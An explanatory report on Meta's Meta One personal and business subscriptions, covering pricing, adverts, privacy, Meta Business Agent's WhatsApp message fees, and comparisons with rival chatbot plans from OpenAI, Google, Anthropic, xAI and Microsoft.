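People disagree about whether viewing Stories anonymously is harmless. BGR's *Instagram Finally Found A Premium Feature You Might Want* noted that it protects the viewer's privacy but may also make stalking easier. Someone might have a good reason to look unseen, such as checking on a relative after an argument. *Meta is now charging users to anonymously view Stories* reported privacy advocates' concern that hidden viewing makes harassment and obsessive monitoring harder to detect. It added that browser extensions and other outside tools had offered hidden viewing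 for years.

Those tools weaken the claim that Meta has created a new danger, but they don't remove the objection. Many people would never install an unofficial tool or trust it with their account, but Meta now offers the same ability inside the app for $3.99 a month.

Users worried about a particular person can still hide their stories from that account or post only to Close Friends. Nothing in Instagram's description suggests that Story Preview gets around these settings. But these settings only help people who already know whom to worry about, and the viewer list was one way to find out.

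### One cent more for Core

Core costs $7.99, about 27% less than the three app plans bought separately. It can also be a good deal for someone who wants only two of them.

| App plans the customer wants | Price separately | Price of Core compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | $5.00 more |
| Instagram Plus or Facebook Plus | $3.99 | $4.00 more |
| WhatsApp Plus and one of the others | $6.98 | $1.01 more |
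| Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus | $7.98 | $0.01 more |
| All three | $10.97 | $2.98 less |

Anyone who wants both Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus can therefore get WhatsApp Plus and more AI use for one extra cent. That is worth the extra cent even for someone who never makes pictures with a chatbot. The comparison may differ in countries where Meta charges other prices.

Sales of Core are an even weaker sign of demand for AI because customers who want only two of the app plans also have a reason to buy Core. There is also no obvious way to divide the $7.99 between the app plans and the AI, since Meta doesn't sell the AI allowance alone to personal users. Subtracting the separate prices of the app plans from the price of Core gives the AI a value of minus $2.98, while counting the whole $7.99 as AI revenue would greatly overstate the AI's share.

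Usage figures would be more helpful. If Meta published how many Core subscribers made more images and videos than the free limits allow, outsiders could see how many were using the extra AI allowance they had paid for. Knowing how many would cancel if Meta removed that allowance would be even more helpful, but Meta is unlikely to test that in public.

Sales of single-app plans are also hard to interpret, because Meta doesn't offer Core everywhere. Someone who buys only Instagram Plus may have decided that the other plans and the AI aren't worth another $4, or may not have been able to buy Core.

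The bundle may suit Meta even if many subscribers ignore the AI. Custom icons and extra pinned chats cost almost nothing to provide, while generating images and videos requires expensive computing, so a subscriber who joins for the fonts and never generates a video is probably more profitable than one who uses the whole allowance.

### Are the plans ad-free?

Paying does not remove adverts. Meta's list of benefits for all six Meta One plans, from Core to the most expensive business plan, doesn't include ad removal, and neither does Instagram's description of Instagram Plus. Under Meta's general terms of service, as quoted by ConductAtlas, people who use the products covered by the terms agree that Meta can show them personalised adverts.

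The day after the May announcement, Miller (2026) wrongly reported in *Meta Introduces Meta One Subscription Service for Ad-Free Experience* that subscribers could use Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp without adverts from $7.99 a month. Among its other mistakes, the article attributes Meta's revenue figures for early 2026 to the first quarter of 2024. AlgeriaTech, a small technology site, correctly reported that none of the consumer plans removed adverts.

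The confusion is understandable because Meta had sold ad-free subscriptions before. The technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that Meta's earlier paid versions focused on fewer or untargeted adverts, while the new ones offered extra features for keen users.

When a customer pays to remove adverts, Meta gains a fee but loses the money it would have earned by showing them. A Meta One subscriber still sees adverts, so the fee adds to what Meta already earns from that person. Meta makes an average of a little over $5 a month per person from advertising, and much more in rich countries. An ad-free Core at $7.99 could easily bring in less than adverts do from an American who uses Instagram every day.

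### The ad-free subscriptions in the EU and the UK

Meta sells an advert-free subscription for Facebook and Instagram, but only in parts of Europe, and it is separate from Meta One. Meta introduced it in the European Union in 2023 to comply with privacy law, according to Analytics Insight's *Meta Launches Paid Subscriptions for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp*. Users could either accept personalised adverts and use the apps for free, or pay to see no adverts.

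The UK plan followed in autumn 2025. Android Authority linked it to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, on "consent or pay" services, which ask people either to accept the use of their data for personalised advertising or to pay a fee to avoid it. Meta therefore had a legal reason to offer this choice in the UK, whereas it sells Instagram Plus because some people may want it.

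The British subscription costs £2.99 a month on the web or £3.99 through the iPhone and Android apps, according to Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK* (2025). Meta charges more in the apps to cover Apple's and Google's fees, as Bloomberg's *Meta Set to Launch Paid Version of Facebook and Instagram for UK* (2025) explained. In the EU, prices started at €5.99 a month in September 2025, according to Her.ie (2025). The cheapest British price was a little over half that. These prices date from 2025 and may have changed.

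These prices cover only the first account. The Keyword's *Meta rolls out £2.99 ad-free subscription for UK users* reported that each additional linked account costs £2 a month on the web or £3 in the apps. Someone with one Facebook and one Instagram account would pay £4.99 a month on the web or £6.99 in the apps, if Meta counts them as two accounts.

Subscribers still see ordinary posts and messages from businesses, according to a 2024 version of Instagram's help page on the European plan. When the plan was new, its terms barred subscribers from running adverts or boosting their own posts, including their listings on Facebook's Marketplace, Social Media Today reported. Meta said that allowing this would require using their information for advertising.

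The ad-free subscription doesn't include any of the Meta One extras. A British user who wants six pinned posts and no adverts would need two subscriptions, assuming Instagram Plus is available to them.

### Can Meta use conversations with its chatbot for adverts?

Meta chooses adverts partly from what people do in its apps, and this now includes what they tell its chatbot. Miller reported that Meta would use chatbot interactions to target adverts from December 2025. A person who asks Meta AI to plan a camping trip could then see more adverts for tents. Miller's article is a weak source because it has errors elsewhere, but this claim matches what Meta announced in October 2025. Meta initially left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of the change, but may have extended it since.

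Buying Meta One doesn't appear to stop Meta from using chatbot conversations to choose adverts. In its descriptions of Core and Premium, Meta offers more use of the chatbot but doesn't promise to keep conversations out of advertising. Subscribers do see adverts, although Miller assumed they wouldn't and that only free users would therefore see ones based on their chats. A Premium customer who uses the chatbot every day may give Meta more information for choosing adverts than someone who rarely opens it.

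The European ad-free subscription offers more protection. Instagram promised on its help page that a subscriber's information "will not be used for ads". Read literally, that promise would cover conversations with Meta AI. But Meta still collects the information, as Android Authority pointed out, and it can still use it for other purposes.

Two privacy policies apply to WhatsApp subscribers. Meta says its own policy covers information about the subscription, such as payment details and the renewal date, while WhatsApp's policy covers use of the app, including paid features such as the extra pinned chats in WhatsApp Plus.

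## What are businesses and creators charged for, and what do Meta's AI business agents do?

Meta sells four professional plans to businesses and creators: Meta One Essential, Advanced, Expert and Max. Creators who subscribe can make more images and videos with Meta AI, while businesses get more use of Meta Business Agent, an AI system that answers their customers in messaging apps. Many of the other benefits, such as clickable links, help with being found in search and the chance to talk to a person at Meta, don't involve AI.

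### Four plans from $14.99 to $499

Prices run from $14.99 a month for Essential to $499 for Max, according to *Meta launches Meta One for Business add-on packages* (Hutchinson, 2026). Advanced cost $49.99 when Meta announced its test in May, and probably still does. Meta's list of benefits doesn't include prices, but Expert probably costs about $150. Meta has sold older Meta Verified plans to creators at $14.99, $49.99, $149.99 and $499.99, and the known Meta One prices match three of these almost exactly.

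The table compares the plans, using the benefits that Meta listed in November.

| | Essential | Advanced | Expert | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $14.99 | $49.99 (May price) | About $150 (estimate) | $499 |
| AI allowance | "More" | "Even more" | "Expanded" | "Maximum" |
| Chats with human support | None listed | 1 a month | 5 a month | As many as needed |
| Instagram posts with links | None listed | 4 a month | 8 a month | 12 a month |
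| Instagram reels with links | None listed | 4 a month | 8 a month | 12 a month |
| Facebook reels with links | None listed | 8 a month | 20 a month | Unlimited |
| Other people who can use the Instagram account | None listed | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Extra visibility in feed and search | None listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credits for WhatsApp broadcasts | None listed | 500 | 1,250 | 5,000 |

Essential is mainly for people who want to prove who they are. It includes a verified badge, monitoring for impostors and a page of up to 20 links for an Instagram bio. It also includes the three app plans, so it overlaps with Core.

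Most of the tools for finding customers start with Advanced. Facebook may feature a subscriber's posts in people's feeds, and Meta makes the profile easier to find in search. Facebook also shows a bolder follow button on the subscriber's reels and automatically invites people who react to a post to follow the account. Staff can work on the Instagram account without sharing a password, and the owner can schedule posts up to a year ahead. Hutchinson reports that the business plans also let a company compare its Instagram results with those of up to ten competitors.

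Instagram doesn't normally make links in captions clickable, which is why so many sellers tell customers to look for the "link in bio". A shop that posts one product a day could add a clickable link to only four of its 30 monthly posts with Advanced, and to 12 with Max.

Max costs ten times as much as Advanced but allows only three times as many linked posts, so a creator who only wants more links would get poor value from it. Of the numbers in the table, only the broadcast credits rise in proportion to the price. Businesses use these credits to send updates or promotions to many WhatsApp contacts as private messages. Max makes more sense for a company with a large social media team, because 30 people can share the account, support is unlimited and Meta will protect up to 50 business accounts from impostors. Max subscribers can also book a call with a Meta adviser every six months.

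Meta promises businesses more use of its AI agent on WhatsApp Business with Essential, Advanced and Max, but for Expert it names Messenger instead. Expert includes everything in Advanced, so its subscribers presumably get more use on both, unless the mention of Messenger is a mistake. A business that wants Expert for its WhatsApp customers should check this before paying.

### What does Meta Business Agent do?

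Meta (2026) introduced the agent on 3 June in *Be There for Every Customer With Meta Business Agent*, on the day of Conversations, its business messaging event in London. It said the agent could answer questions about a business, recommend products, book appointments, identify promising customers and close sales. Search Engine Land's *Meta Business Agents are here. Marketers should pay attention* (2026), written by an attendee, describes the launch as the centre of the keynote.

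Businesses could already use simpler chatbots on Meta's apps. The new agent could also act on a business's behalf, according to Reuters' *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026). For example, an older chatbot might tell a customer that a salon had a free slot on Friday, while the agent is supposed to book the appointment.

Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* includes an example of a sale. A shop reminds a customer on WhatsApp about items left in an online basket. The customer asks whether one of them comes in a size Small, then whether the shop has it in white, and the agent answers both questions. The customer wants to pay but has an expired card, so the agent passes the conversation to a member of staff. After they sort out the payment, the shop sends an order confirmation.

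To answer the first two questions, the agent needs information about what the shop sells. It can base product recommendations on the business's catalogue, but information that changes by the hour, such as stock levels or delivery progress, is usually stored in other systems. Meta therefore launched the Meta Business Agent Platform on the same day to connect agents to hundreds of outside services, including the online shopping services Shopify and Shopee and the customer support system Zendesk. Larger companies can also use the platform to set rules for their agents and measure the results.

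The business decides when a person takes over from the agent. A furniture shop might let the agent explain delivery times but send every complaint to the manager. Meta didn't explain in the announcement how the agent recognises when to hand over, or what a customer sees if nobody is at work when it does. It also gave no figures for how often the agent answers correctly. A business can test some of this without adding a payment method, as long as the agent replies only to a list of chosen testers.

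The agent was already working on WhatsApp and Messenger in June, and Meta said it was adding Instagram. It replies in the customer's language and tries to match the business's tone. On WhatsApp, it can reply only within 24 hours of the customer's last message. A business that wants to write first, or after the 24 hours, has to use one of WhatsApp's message templates.

Meta also presented the agent as an assistant to the business owner. It can prepare a morning briefing on overnight chats, though only a small number of businesses got this feature at first. Meta planned to add market research and calendar management later.

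### One million businesses

When Meta introduced Meta Business Agent in June, it said more than one million businesses were already using one on WhatsApp and Messenger. Reuters reported that these businesses were using earlier chatbot versions. In its *Meta AI Vision Report* in July, Meta (2026) also reported more than one million businesses using "AI-enabled chatbots" with customers each week. These figures are good evidence that businesses will let software answer their customers, but not that they were already letting it book appointments and close sales.

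One million businesses is also a small share of those Meta could reach. More than 200 million businesses use WhatsApp's business services, according to *Meta vai cobrar por respostas de empresas no WhatsApp Business* (Domingues, 2026), a Brazilian report on the new fees. Even if all one million were on WhatsApp, they would be about 0.5% of that total.

Meta gave a much larger figure in June, when it reported more than a billion active conversations a day between people and businesses on its apps. That figure counts all of them, including those in which people write every message, so it shows how much work the agent could take on rather than how much it does now.

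Meta said it was expanding the agent to businesses of all sizes "globally", but didn't publish a list of launch countries. Particle News' *Meta launches business agent across WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger* reports earlier pilots in India, Mexico and Brazil. The June launch was much wider than the test of the professional plans.

### How does Meta charge for the agent?

Businesses could get started with Meta's AI business agent for free in June, and Meta said it would offer the agent through paid subscriptions in the coming months. According to Particle News, smaller firms subscribe through Meta One, while large customers of the WhatsApp Business Platform pay based on use.

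The WhatsApp Business app is free, and a shopkeeper can run it from a phone. The Platform is a separate product that connects WhatsApp to a company's own software, such as its customer records or call centre. Domingues reports that the new message fees apply only to businesses on the Platform, so a shopkeeper using the app doesn't pay them.

Until the summer, companies on the Platform could reply to customers for free. Meta has since introduced these fees:

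| Message to a customer | Fee began | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Reply written by Meta Business Agent | 1 August 2026 | $2 per million tokens, or about 4 to 5 cents a message |
| Reply written by staff or another company's AI | 1 October 2026 | First 1,000 a month free, then a rate that depends on the customer's country |
| Order confirmation or similar notice, sent as a reply | 1 October 2026 | A rate that depends on the customer's country |

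In Brazil, the rate for the last two is 0.68 cents. Meta still charges separately for marketing messages and for login codes. Customers never pay to write to a business.

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Meta estimates that the agent uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens per message, although a 100-word reply contains fewer than 200. Most of the rest is probably text the model has to process before it can answer, such as the shop's instructions, its product information and the conversation so far. This would explain why a message answering an easy question isn't much cheaper than one answering a hard question. In Meta's example, a customer who asks about opening hours gets four messages from the agent, at a total cost of 16 to 20 cents. Help with assembling a product takes ten messages and costs 40 to 50 cents.

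If a customer starts a conversation by tapping an advert for the shop, and the shop replies within 24 hours, Meta doesn't charge for most messages for up to seven days, but it still charges for the AI agent's replies.

### A furniture shop's monthly bill

Suppose a small furniture shop in Brazil has connected WhatsApp to its sales software, so it uses the Platform. In one month, the agent handles 200 simple enquiries and 100 complex ones, each the same length as in Meta's examples. Staff send another 1,200 replies, and the shop sends 150 order confirmations in response to customers.

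| Item | Price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 simple enquiries (800 agent messages) | 16–20 cents each | $32.00–$40.00 |
| 100 complex enquiries (1,000 agent messages) | 40–50 cents each | $40.00–$50.00 |
| 1,200 staff replies | First 1,000 free, then 0.68 cents | $1.36 |
| 150 order confirmations | 0.68 cents each | $1.02 |
| Total | | $74.38–$92.38 |

The agent accounts for about 97% of the bill. If staff answered the simple enquiries instead, also with four messages each, the shop would pay Meta $5.44 for them rather than $32 to $40. But they would have to write 800 messages, and an hour or two of wages could easily cost more than the difference. The agent is easier to justify at night, when the shop would otherwise have to pay night staff or leave customers waiting.

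If the shop used the free WhatsApp Business app instead, it would pay no message fees for staff replies, and it could buy Essential for $14.99 to get more use of the agent. Meta doesn't say how many of the agent's 1,800 messages the plan would cover.

The token price gives a rough estimate of the plans' message allowances. At $2 per million tokens, $14.99 would buy 300 to 375 messages, and $49.99, the May price of Advanced, would buy 1,000 to 1,250. If Meta set its allowances this way, neither plan would be enough for the shop. The real allowances could be smaller, because the plans include many other benefits, or larger, because Meta can count on some subscribers hardly using the agent. Meta also doesn't say whether the agent stops replying when the allowance runs out, which matters more to a shop than to someone making pictures for fun.

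A company on the Platform probably can't use a Meta One allowance to lower its token bill. Meta says free messages and volume discounts don't apply to the agent there, and it mentions no deduction for subscribers. If the furniture shop stayed on the Platform and bought Essential for the badge, it would probably pay $14.99 on top of the total in the table.

Neither bill includes tax, marketing messages or the shop's other software. Both could change soon, because Meta can revise its WhatsApp rates at the start of each quarter with as little as one month's notice.

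### Is the agent cheaper than its rivals?

Companies on the Platform can also use another firm's AI to answer customers. Since October, those that do have had to pay Meta's message fee as well as the AI supplier, whereas the price of Meta's agent includes message delivery.

Meta estimates that 10,000 replies to customers in Brazil would cost $400 to $500 with its agent and about $968 with an advanced model from another company. That comparison leaves out cheaper models. On another page, Meta estimates that a simpler outside model would cost about $27 per 1,000 replies, including delivery, compared with $40 to $50 for its own agent. A shop whose customers mostly ask about opening hours may well find the simpler model good enough. These competitor prices are Meta's own estimates, so a business would need real quotes to confirm them.

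The new fee also hurts cheap competitors the most. It adds about a third to the cost of a 2-cent reply from an outside model, but less than a tenth to the cost of a 9-cent reply. Domingues writes that Meta wants to encourage businesses to adopt its own agent, as well as to earn new revenue. The fees have that effect, although Meta says they are meant to reflect the value of the messages to businesses.

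Guilherme Rocha, the head of HelenaCRM, a Brazilian company that sells WhatsApp automation, told Domingues that businesses would now have to watch how many messages they need to solve a customer's problem, as well as how fast they reply. HelenaCRM stands to gain if companies redesign their customer service, but the advice makes sense given the prices, since an agent that asks three unnecessary questions adds 12 to 15 cents to the bill.

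### Should businesses have to pay for reach and support?

Critics object more to some of the things Meta sells with the AI than to the AI's price. WERSM's *Meta Launches Plus Subscriptions for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* compared Advanced to "an algorithmic advantage package", because it included featured placement in feeds and a higher position in search results. Space near the top of a feed is limited, so a café that pays to move up pushes down a non-paying café whose posts may be just as good. The second café may then feel it has to subscribe just to regain its old position.

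Meta has sold reach through advertising for years, but Instagram and Facebook label adverts, so people know someone paid for them. Meta doesn't mention a label for subscribers' posts or search results in its description of the professional plans. Without one, people searching for a plumber couldn't tell whether the first result was the most relevant or had paid for help with being found.

The size of the advantage is unknown. In May, Tolomia reported that Advanced would give subscribers a higher ranking in search. In November, Meta was more cautious, offering an "opportunity" to appear in Facebook's feed and saying it would make profiles easier to find. A subscriber could pay for months without knowing whether either benefit had brought in any customers.

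The complaint about the lack of human support is stronger. *Meta enters consumer AI race with paid Meta One subscriptions* calls it a "long-standing grievance" among small businesses on Meta's platforms. A business that loses access to its Instagram account may lose most of its orders until it gets the account back. If Meta locked the account by mistake, the owner would be paying Meta to fix its own error.

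The new plans' limits on support look worse beside Meta's older plans. The cheapest Meta Verified plan for creators costs $14.99, the same as Essential. It offers chat or email with support staff at any hour, although Meta warns that some subscribers may not get this, while Essential lists no human support. Advanced costs more than three times as much and includes one chat a month, which is little help if the first chat doesn't solve the problem. Subscribers also get the app plans and more AI, but extras such as custom fonts are unlikely to matter to a business owner with a locked account.

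Meta doesn't seem to have answered these objections directly. According to FOX 5 NY's *Meta unveils subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp*, it has said the professional plans are meant to help people grow their audiences and manage their online presence. In September it again described Meta One as a way to help businesses grow. A defender could add that support staff cost money, and that a company with billions of free users can't offer all of them a personal conversation. That is a fair reason to charge for strategy advice or quick answers to routine questions, but a much weaker reason to charge for help with Meta's own mistakes.

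Meta bars governments and politicians from the professional plans as well as the personal ones, so a candidate isn't supposed to pay for a better place in search during an election. The rule also prevents a town council from subscribing to get help from a person at Meta in recovering a hacked page.

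## How do Meta's prices compare with those of other chatbots?

Alternatives to Meta AI include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. All five, like Meta AI, have a free version. The table gives the monthly US prices of their personal plans in late May 2026, when Meta announced its own plans, and the latest prices, as of early December.

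| Company | Date | About $8 | About $20 | $100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | May | Meta One Plus $7.99 | Meta One Premium $19.99 | None |
| | December | Meta One Core $7.99 | Meta One Premium $19.99 | None |
| OpenAI | May | ChatGPT Go $8 | ChatGPT Plus $20 | Pro $100 or $200 |
| | December | ChatGPT Go $8 | ChatGPT Plus $20 | Pro $100, $200 or $500 |
| Google | May | AI Plus $7.99 | AI Pro $19.99 | AI Ultra from $99.99 |
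| | December | AI Plus $4.99 | AI Pro $19.99 | AI Ultra $99.99 or $199.99 |
| Anthropic | May | None | Claude Pro $20 | Max $100 or $200 |
| | December | None | Claude Pro $20 | Max $100; Ultra costs more |
| xAI | May | X Premium $8, SuperGrok Lite $10 | SuperGrok $30 | SuperGrok Heavy $300 |
| | December | Plus $8 | Premium $30 | Super $100, Ultra $200 |
| Microsoft | May | 365 Personal $9.99, Family $12.99 | 365 Premium $19.99 | Unclear |
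| | December | 365 Personal $9.99, Family $12.99 | 365 Premium $19.99 | 365 Pro $99.99 |

Microsoft's May prices are the ones Office Watch recorded when Premium launched in October 2025. Microsoft still charged the same in November 2026.

The biggest changes were to the most expensive plans. OpenAI added a $500 plan with faster versions of its strongest models, according to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. In May, Anthropic sold two sizes of Max, according to its *Choosing a Claude plan*. It now sells a single $100 Max plan and a higher tier called Ultra. Leviim (2026) reports in *Grok Pricing 2026* that xAI replaced all its plans on 12 October. The new plans combine Grok with paid features on the social network X and with Cursor, a coding tool.

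### Did Meta undercut OpenAI and Google?

When Meta announced its plans, the $7.99 plan cost less than half as much as ChatGPT Plus or Google AI Pro, but OpenAI and Google each already sold a cheaper plan at practically the same price as Meta's. The Next Web reported the price difference correctly but wrongly said that neither company had an offer at that level.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 and extended it to 170 more countries over the following months. On 16 January 2026 it began selling Go everywhere ChatGPT is available, at $8 in the US, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Four months later, Meta announced a plan that was one cent cheaper.

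Google AI Plus started in Indonesia and reached 40 more countries in September 2025, according to Shah (2025), an engineering director at Google. Android Central's *Google is finally bringing a cheaper AI Plus subscription to the US* dates the American launch to January 2026. The plan cost $7.99 in the US until 8 June, Droid Life (2026) reports, so its price was the same as Meta's on the day of Meta's announcement.

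Twelve days later, Google cut the price of AI Plus to $4.99 and doubled its storage to 400 gigabytes, as 9to5Google's *Google AI Plus gets price drop to $4.99 and storage bump* (2026) reported. That made Meta's plan the more expensive of the two. Meta's test was not due to start until that month.

Google may have cut its price for reasons unrelated to Meta. Gizchina's *Google AI Plus Is Now $4.99 a Month* notes that the cut came after Apple announced an AI version of its voice assistant, Siri, and while Google was reorganising all its AI plans. Google also cut the plan's annual price from $79.99 to $49.99. Meta lists no annual discount, so twelve months of Core cost $95.88, nearly twice as much.

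### What does $8 buy?

Meta offers ordinary conversation for free and charges for costly extras, and OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In April, free ChatGPT users could send ten messages every five hours, according to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026). By November, they had unlimited text chats, subject to rules against abuse, according to a copy of OpenAI's *Pricing* page.

That took away one of Go's main attractions, since OpenAI had advertised in January that Go offered ten times as many messages as the free version. Go now mostly adds images, file uploads, voice chats and longer memory. Lindy, a company that sells AI software, lists the same models for Free and Go, so paying $8 doesn't buy better answers from ChatGPT either.

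Google AI Plus offers more for less money. It doubles the free usage limits, adds video generation, and includes 400 gigabytes of storage that the subscriber can share with five relatives. In the US, someone could buy both Google AI Plus and WhatsApp Plus for $7.98, one cent less than Core. They would miss the Instagram and Facebook extras and the larger allowance in Meta AI, but they would get storage for their photos.

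The plan most like Core is xAI's Plus, which also combines AI with extras on a social network. For $8, subscribers get a checkmark on X, fewer adverts and more use of Grok, including its image generator and coding tools. Core includes video generation, but Leviim's comparison shows it only from xAI's $30 plan.

Microsoft 365 Personal costs $2 more than Core and is mainly a subscription to Word, Excel and other office programs, with a terabyte of storage. It includes a small AI allowance, which Office Watch's *Copilot Access Levels for Microsoft 365 Consumer Plans* puts at 60 credits a month for common tasks such as editing text in Word and making images. Anthropic has no plan between its free version and the $20 plan.

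Core is therefore a reasonable purchase for someone who wants the app plans anyway or makes a lot of short videos. For general AI use, Google AI Plus looks like the better deal, but it's impossible to be sure because Meta hasn't published its limits.

### What does $20 buy?

The differences are much larger at about $20. The next table uses the companies' own descriptions from late 2026, including Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every individual* and xAI's *Pricing*. xAI has no $20 plan, so the table shows its $30 plan instead.

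| Plan | Models and reasoning | Images and video | Coding tool | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta One Premium, $19.99 | No extra benefit listed | "Expanded" use of both | None listed | None listed |
| ChatGPT Plus, $20 | Advanced reasoning models | More complex images | Codex | None listed |
| Google AI Pro, $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon | Both | Antigravity | 5 TB |
| Claude Pro, $20 | Claude Opus | None listed | Claude Code | None listed |
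| Microsoft 365 Premium, $19.99 | "Extensive" deep reasoning | "Extensive" use of images | None listed | 2 TB |
| xAI Premium, $30 | Latest Grok models | Both | Grok Build and Cursor | None listed |

Premium is harder to justify than Core. Most rivals' $20 plans include things free users can't get, such as a stronger model or a full coding tool, while Meta mostly sells higher limits on features free users already have.

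Premium includes the three app plans, which cost $10.97 separately. A customer who would have bought all three pays about $9 more for the extra AI and the longer use of conversation focus on Meta's glasses. For anyone else, Premium's value depends on how many images and videos they make.

Google and Microsoft also include services that have little to do with chatbots. Google AI Pro comes with a subscription for home cameras and YouTube Premium Lite, which removes adverts from most videos. Microsoft 365 Premium lets six people use the office programs, though only the person who pays gets the AI features.

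Other companies often show fewer adverts to customers who pay more. OpenAI said in January that it would test adverts in ChatGPT's free version and in Go, but keep Plus and Pro ad-free. On X, the $30 plan removes adverts from most of the service. Meta One Premium doesn't remove adverts from Facebook or Instagram.

Plans that cost $100 or more mainly offer more use of the same tools. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a plan with five times the usage of Claude Pro for five times the price. Google offers 20 times AI Pro's usage for ten times the price. xAI recommends its $100 plan for people who use agents every day. OpenAI and xAI also include always-on agents, called Dot and Grok Bot, in some of their plans. Meta One has no personal plan at this price, and without a coding tool it would have little to offer programmers, who can easily use that much computing in a working day.

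### Which companies say how much you can use?

Most rivals say more about their limits than Meta does. Google says AI Plus allows twice as much use as the free version, and AI Pro four times as much. Anthropic and xAI also publish multiples. As Leviim points out, a multiple like "four times Plus" helps a buyer choose between two plans from the same company, though it doesn't show how many messages they can send. Meta gives no multiple for Core and Premium.

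Google gives more precise figures for some of its limits. Its help pages list daily image and video limits, and it gives AI Plus subscribers 200 credits for its film-making tool, Flow, and AI Pro subscribers 1,000. Microsoft is nearly as vague as Meta. Its October guide to AI usage describes limits that run from "standard" through "extensive" to "highest", although subscribers can check their remaining credits in their account.

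Several rivals also refill their allowances more often than Meta does. Gemini's refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit, and Claude's works in a similar way. The allowance for xAI's Grok refreshes weekly. A Meta One Core subscriber who uses up the month's allowance in ten days has to wait about three weeks for the next one, while a Grok subscriber waits a week at most. Google, Anthropic and xAI sell extra usage to people who can't wait, and OpenAI does so for some features, but Meta lists no such option.

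Even companies that publish limits can change them. Google now counts a complicated request as more use than a simple one, and PhoneArena's *Google just shook up its AI plans* warned that Google could use this to quietly reduce what subscribers get without changing the price. In September, OpenAI emailed customers on its $200 plan about a smaller allowance for coding and other work, then cancelled the cut.

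### Does paying get you a better model?

Anthropic's customers get stronger models as they pay more. Free Claude users can choose Sonnet or Haiku, the smaller models. According to Anthropic's plan comparison, Pro adds Opus, but Pro subscribers have to buy credits to use Fable, the most powerful model. Max subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

Google also offers different models on different plans in the Gemini app, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen in AI Plus, Neon in AI Pro and Carbon in AI Ultra. AI Pro subscribers can also use Carbon in Google Search. OpenAI reserves its advanced reasoning models for Plus and above. Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra only in Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks, while the more expensive Pro plans also include an Astra-powered model in ordinary chat.

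Meta doesn't promise subscribers a better text model. This is good for free users, because Meta doesn't appear to be reserving its best chatbot for people who pay. But someone who finds Meta AI's answers disappointing can't expect Premium to improve them.

Because of these differences, rankings of AI models are a poor guide to the cheaper subscriptions. Independent testers usually run each company's strongest model, often at its highest setting. A good score for Claude Fable is little help in judging what a Claude Pro subscriber gets without buying extra credits, and a good score for GPT-6 Astra is even less help in judging ChatGPT Go. The fair comparison is between Core and Gemini 4 Hydrogen or the everyday version of ChatGPT, and between Premium and Claude Opus, Gemini 4 Neon or the reasoning models in ChatGPT Plus.

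People can ask the free versions of Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini the same ten questions from their own work and see which answers they prefer. This won't show what the stronger paid models can do, but it is a fair test of Meta AI, because Meta doesn't advertise a stronger text model at any price.

### What does $7.99 mean in Singapore and Bolivia?

Meta announced its prices in US dollars, even for a test in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. Customers may have seen a different amount in their app store. But if Meta only converted the dollar price into local currency, it charged people with very different incomes the same amount.

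Economic output per person is roughly $90,000 a year in Singapore, $6,000 in Guatemala and $4,000 in Bolivia. A year of Core would cost about 0.1% of that in Singapore, 1.6% in Guatemala and 2.4% in Bolivia. Output per person is only a rough guide to what people typically earn. For Core to cost the same share of output per person in Bolivia as in Singapore, its price would have to be about 36 cents a month.

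Meta could hardly sell much AI at that price, because generating an image takes as much computing for a customer in La Paz as for one in Singapore. xAI charges software developers 2 to 8 cents per image, according to Leviim. At those rates, 36 cents would buy 4 to 18 images, and $7.99 would buy about 100 to 400. Meta's costs may be lower, since xAI's prices presumably include a profit.

Rivals often charge similar amounts in rich and poor countries too. After the June cut, Gizchina listed Google AI Plus at 7 Canadian dollars, £4.50, €5 and 400 Indian rupees, all worth roughly $4 to $6. Office Watch lists Microsoft 365 Premium at 1,999 rupees in India, including tax, which is about what Americans pay.

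OpenAI adjusts the price of its Go plan in some markets, and Meta already charges about half the US price for Instagram Plus in Japan. Meta can discount app plans like this one more easily because they cost almost nothing to provide. A cheaper AI plan would probably need a smaller usage allowance.

### Why do so many plans cost $20?

ChatGPT Plus had already cost $20 a month for three years when Meta chose its prices, according to Fritz AI. Google AI Pro, Claude Pro, Microsoft 365 Premium and Meta One Premium all cost within a cent of that, although they include very different things. Google has to pay for five terabytes of storage, for example, while Anthropic doesn't. If each company had based its price on its own costs, the prices would be very unlikely to match so closely. The companies have more likely copied one another or settled on what customers now expect a chatbot to cost.

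The expensive plans show the same pattern. Google's top plan cost $250, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's cost $200. Google cut its price in May, which PhoneArena called "less a gift and more a correction". By December, all of the six companies except Meta sold a personal plan for $99.99 or $100.

Companies seem to prefer adding features to the $20 plan over cutting its price. Before Premium, Microsoft charged $20 a month for Copilot Pro on top of its office programs. Office Watch calculated that a family buying both paid $370 a year, while Premium now provides both for $199.99. xAI charges more for its $30 plan, but it also emphasized what it had added, saying the new plan's contents had previously cost $90 a month in total.

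The $20 price may not last. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, said pricing would "significantly evolve" and compared unlimited AI plans to "unlimited electricity". The spread of usage limits suggests that other companies also worry about customers who use far more than they pay for.

### Where did the $8 plans come from?

OpenAI and Google first tried their cheaper plans in India and Indonesia, where far fewer people can afford $20 a month, and started selling them to Americans later. OpenAI says that strong early use of its cheaper plan, Go, helped persuade it to sell the plan everywhere. Companies usually describe their own launches favorably, but OpenAI did expand the plan quickly, which is consistent with its account.

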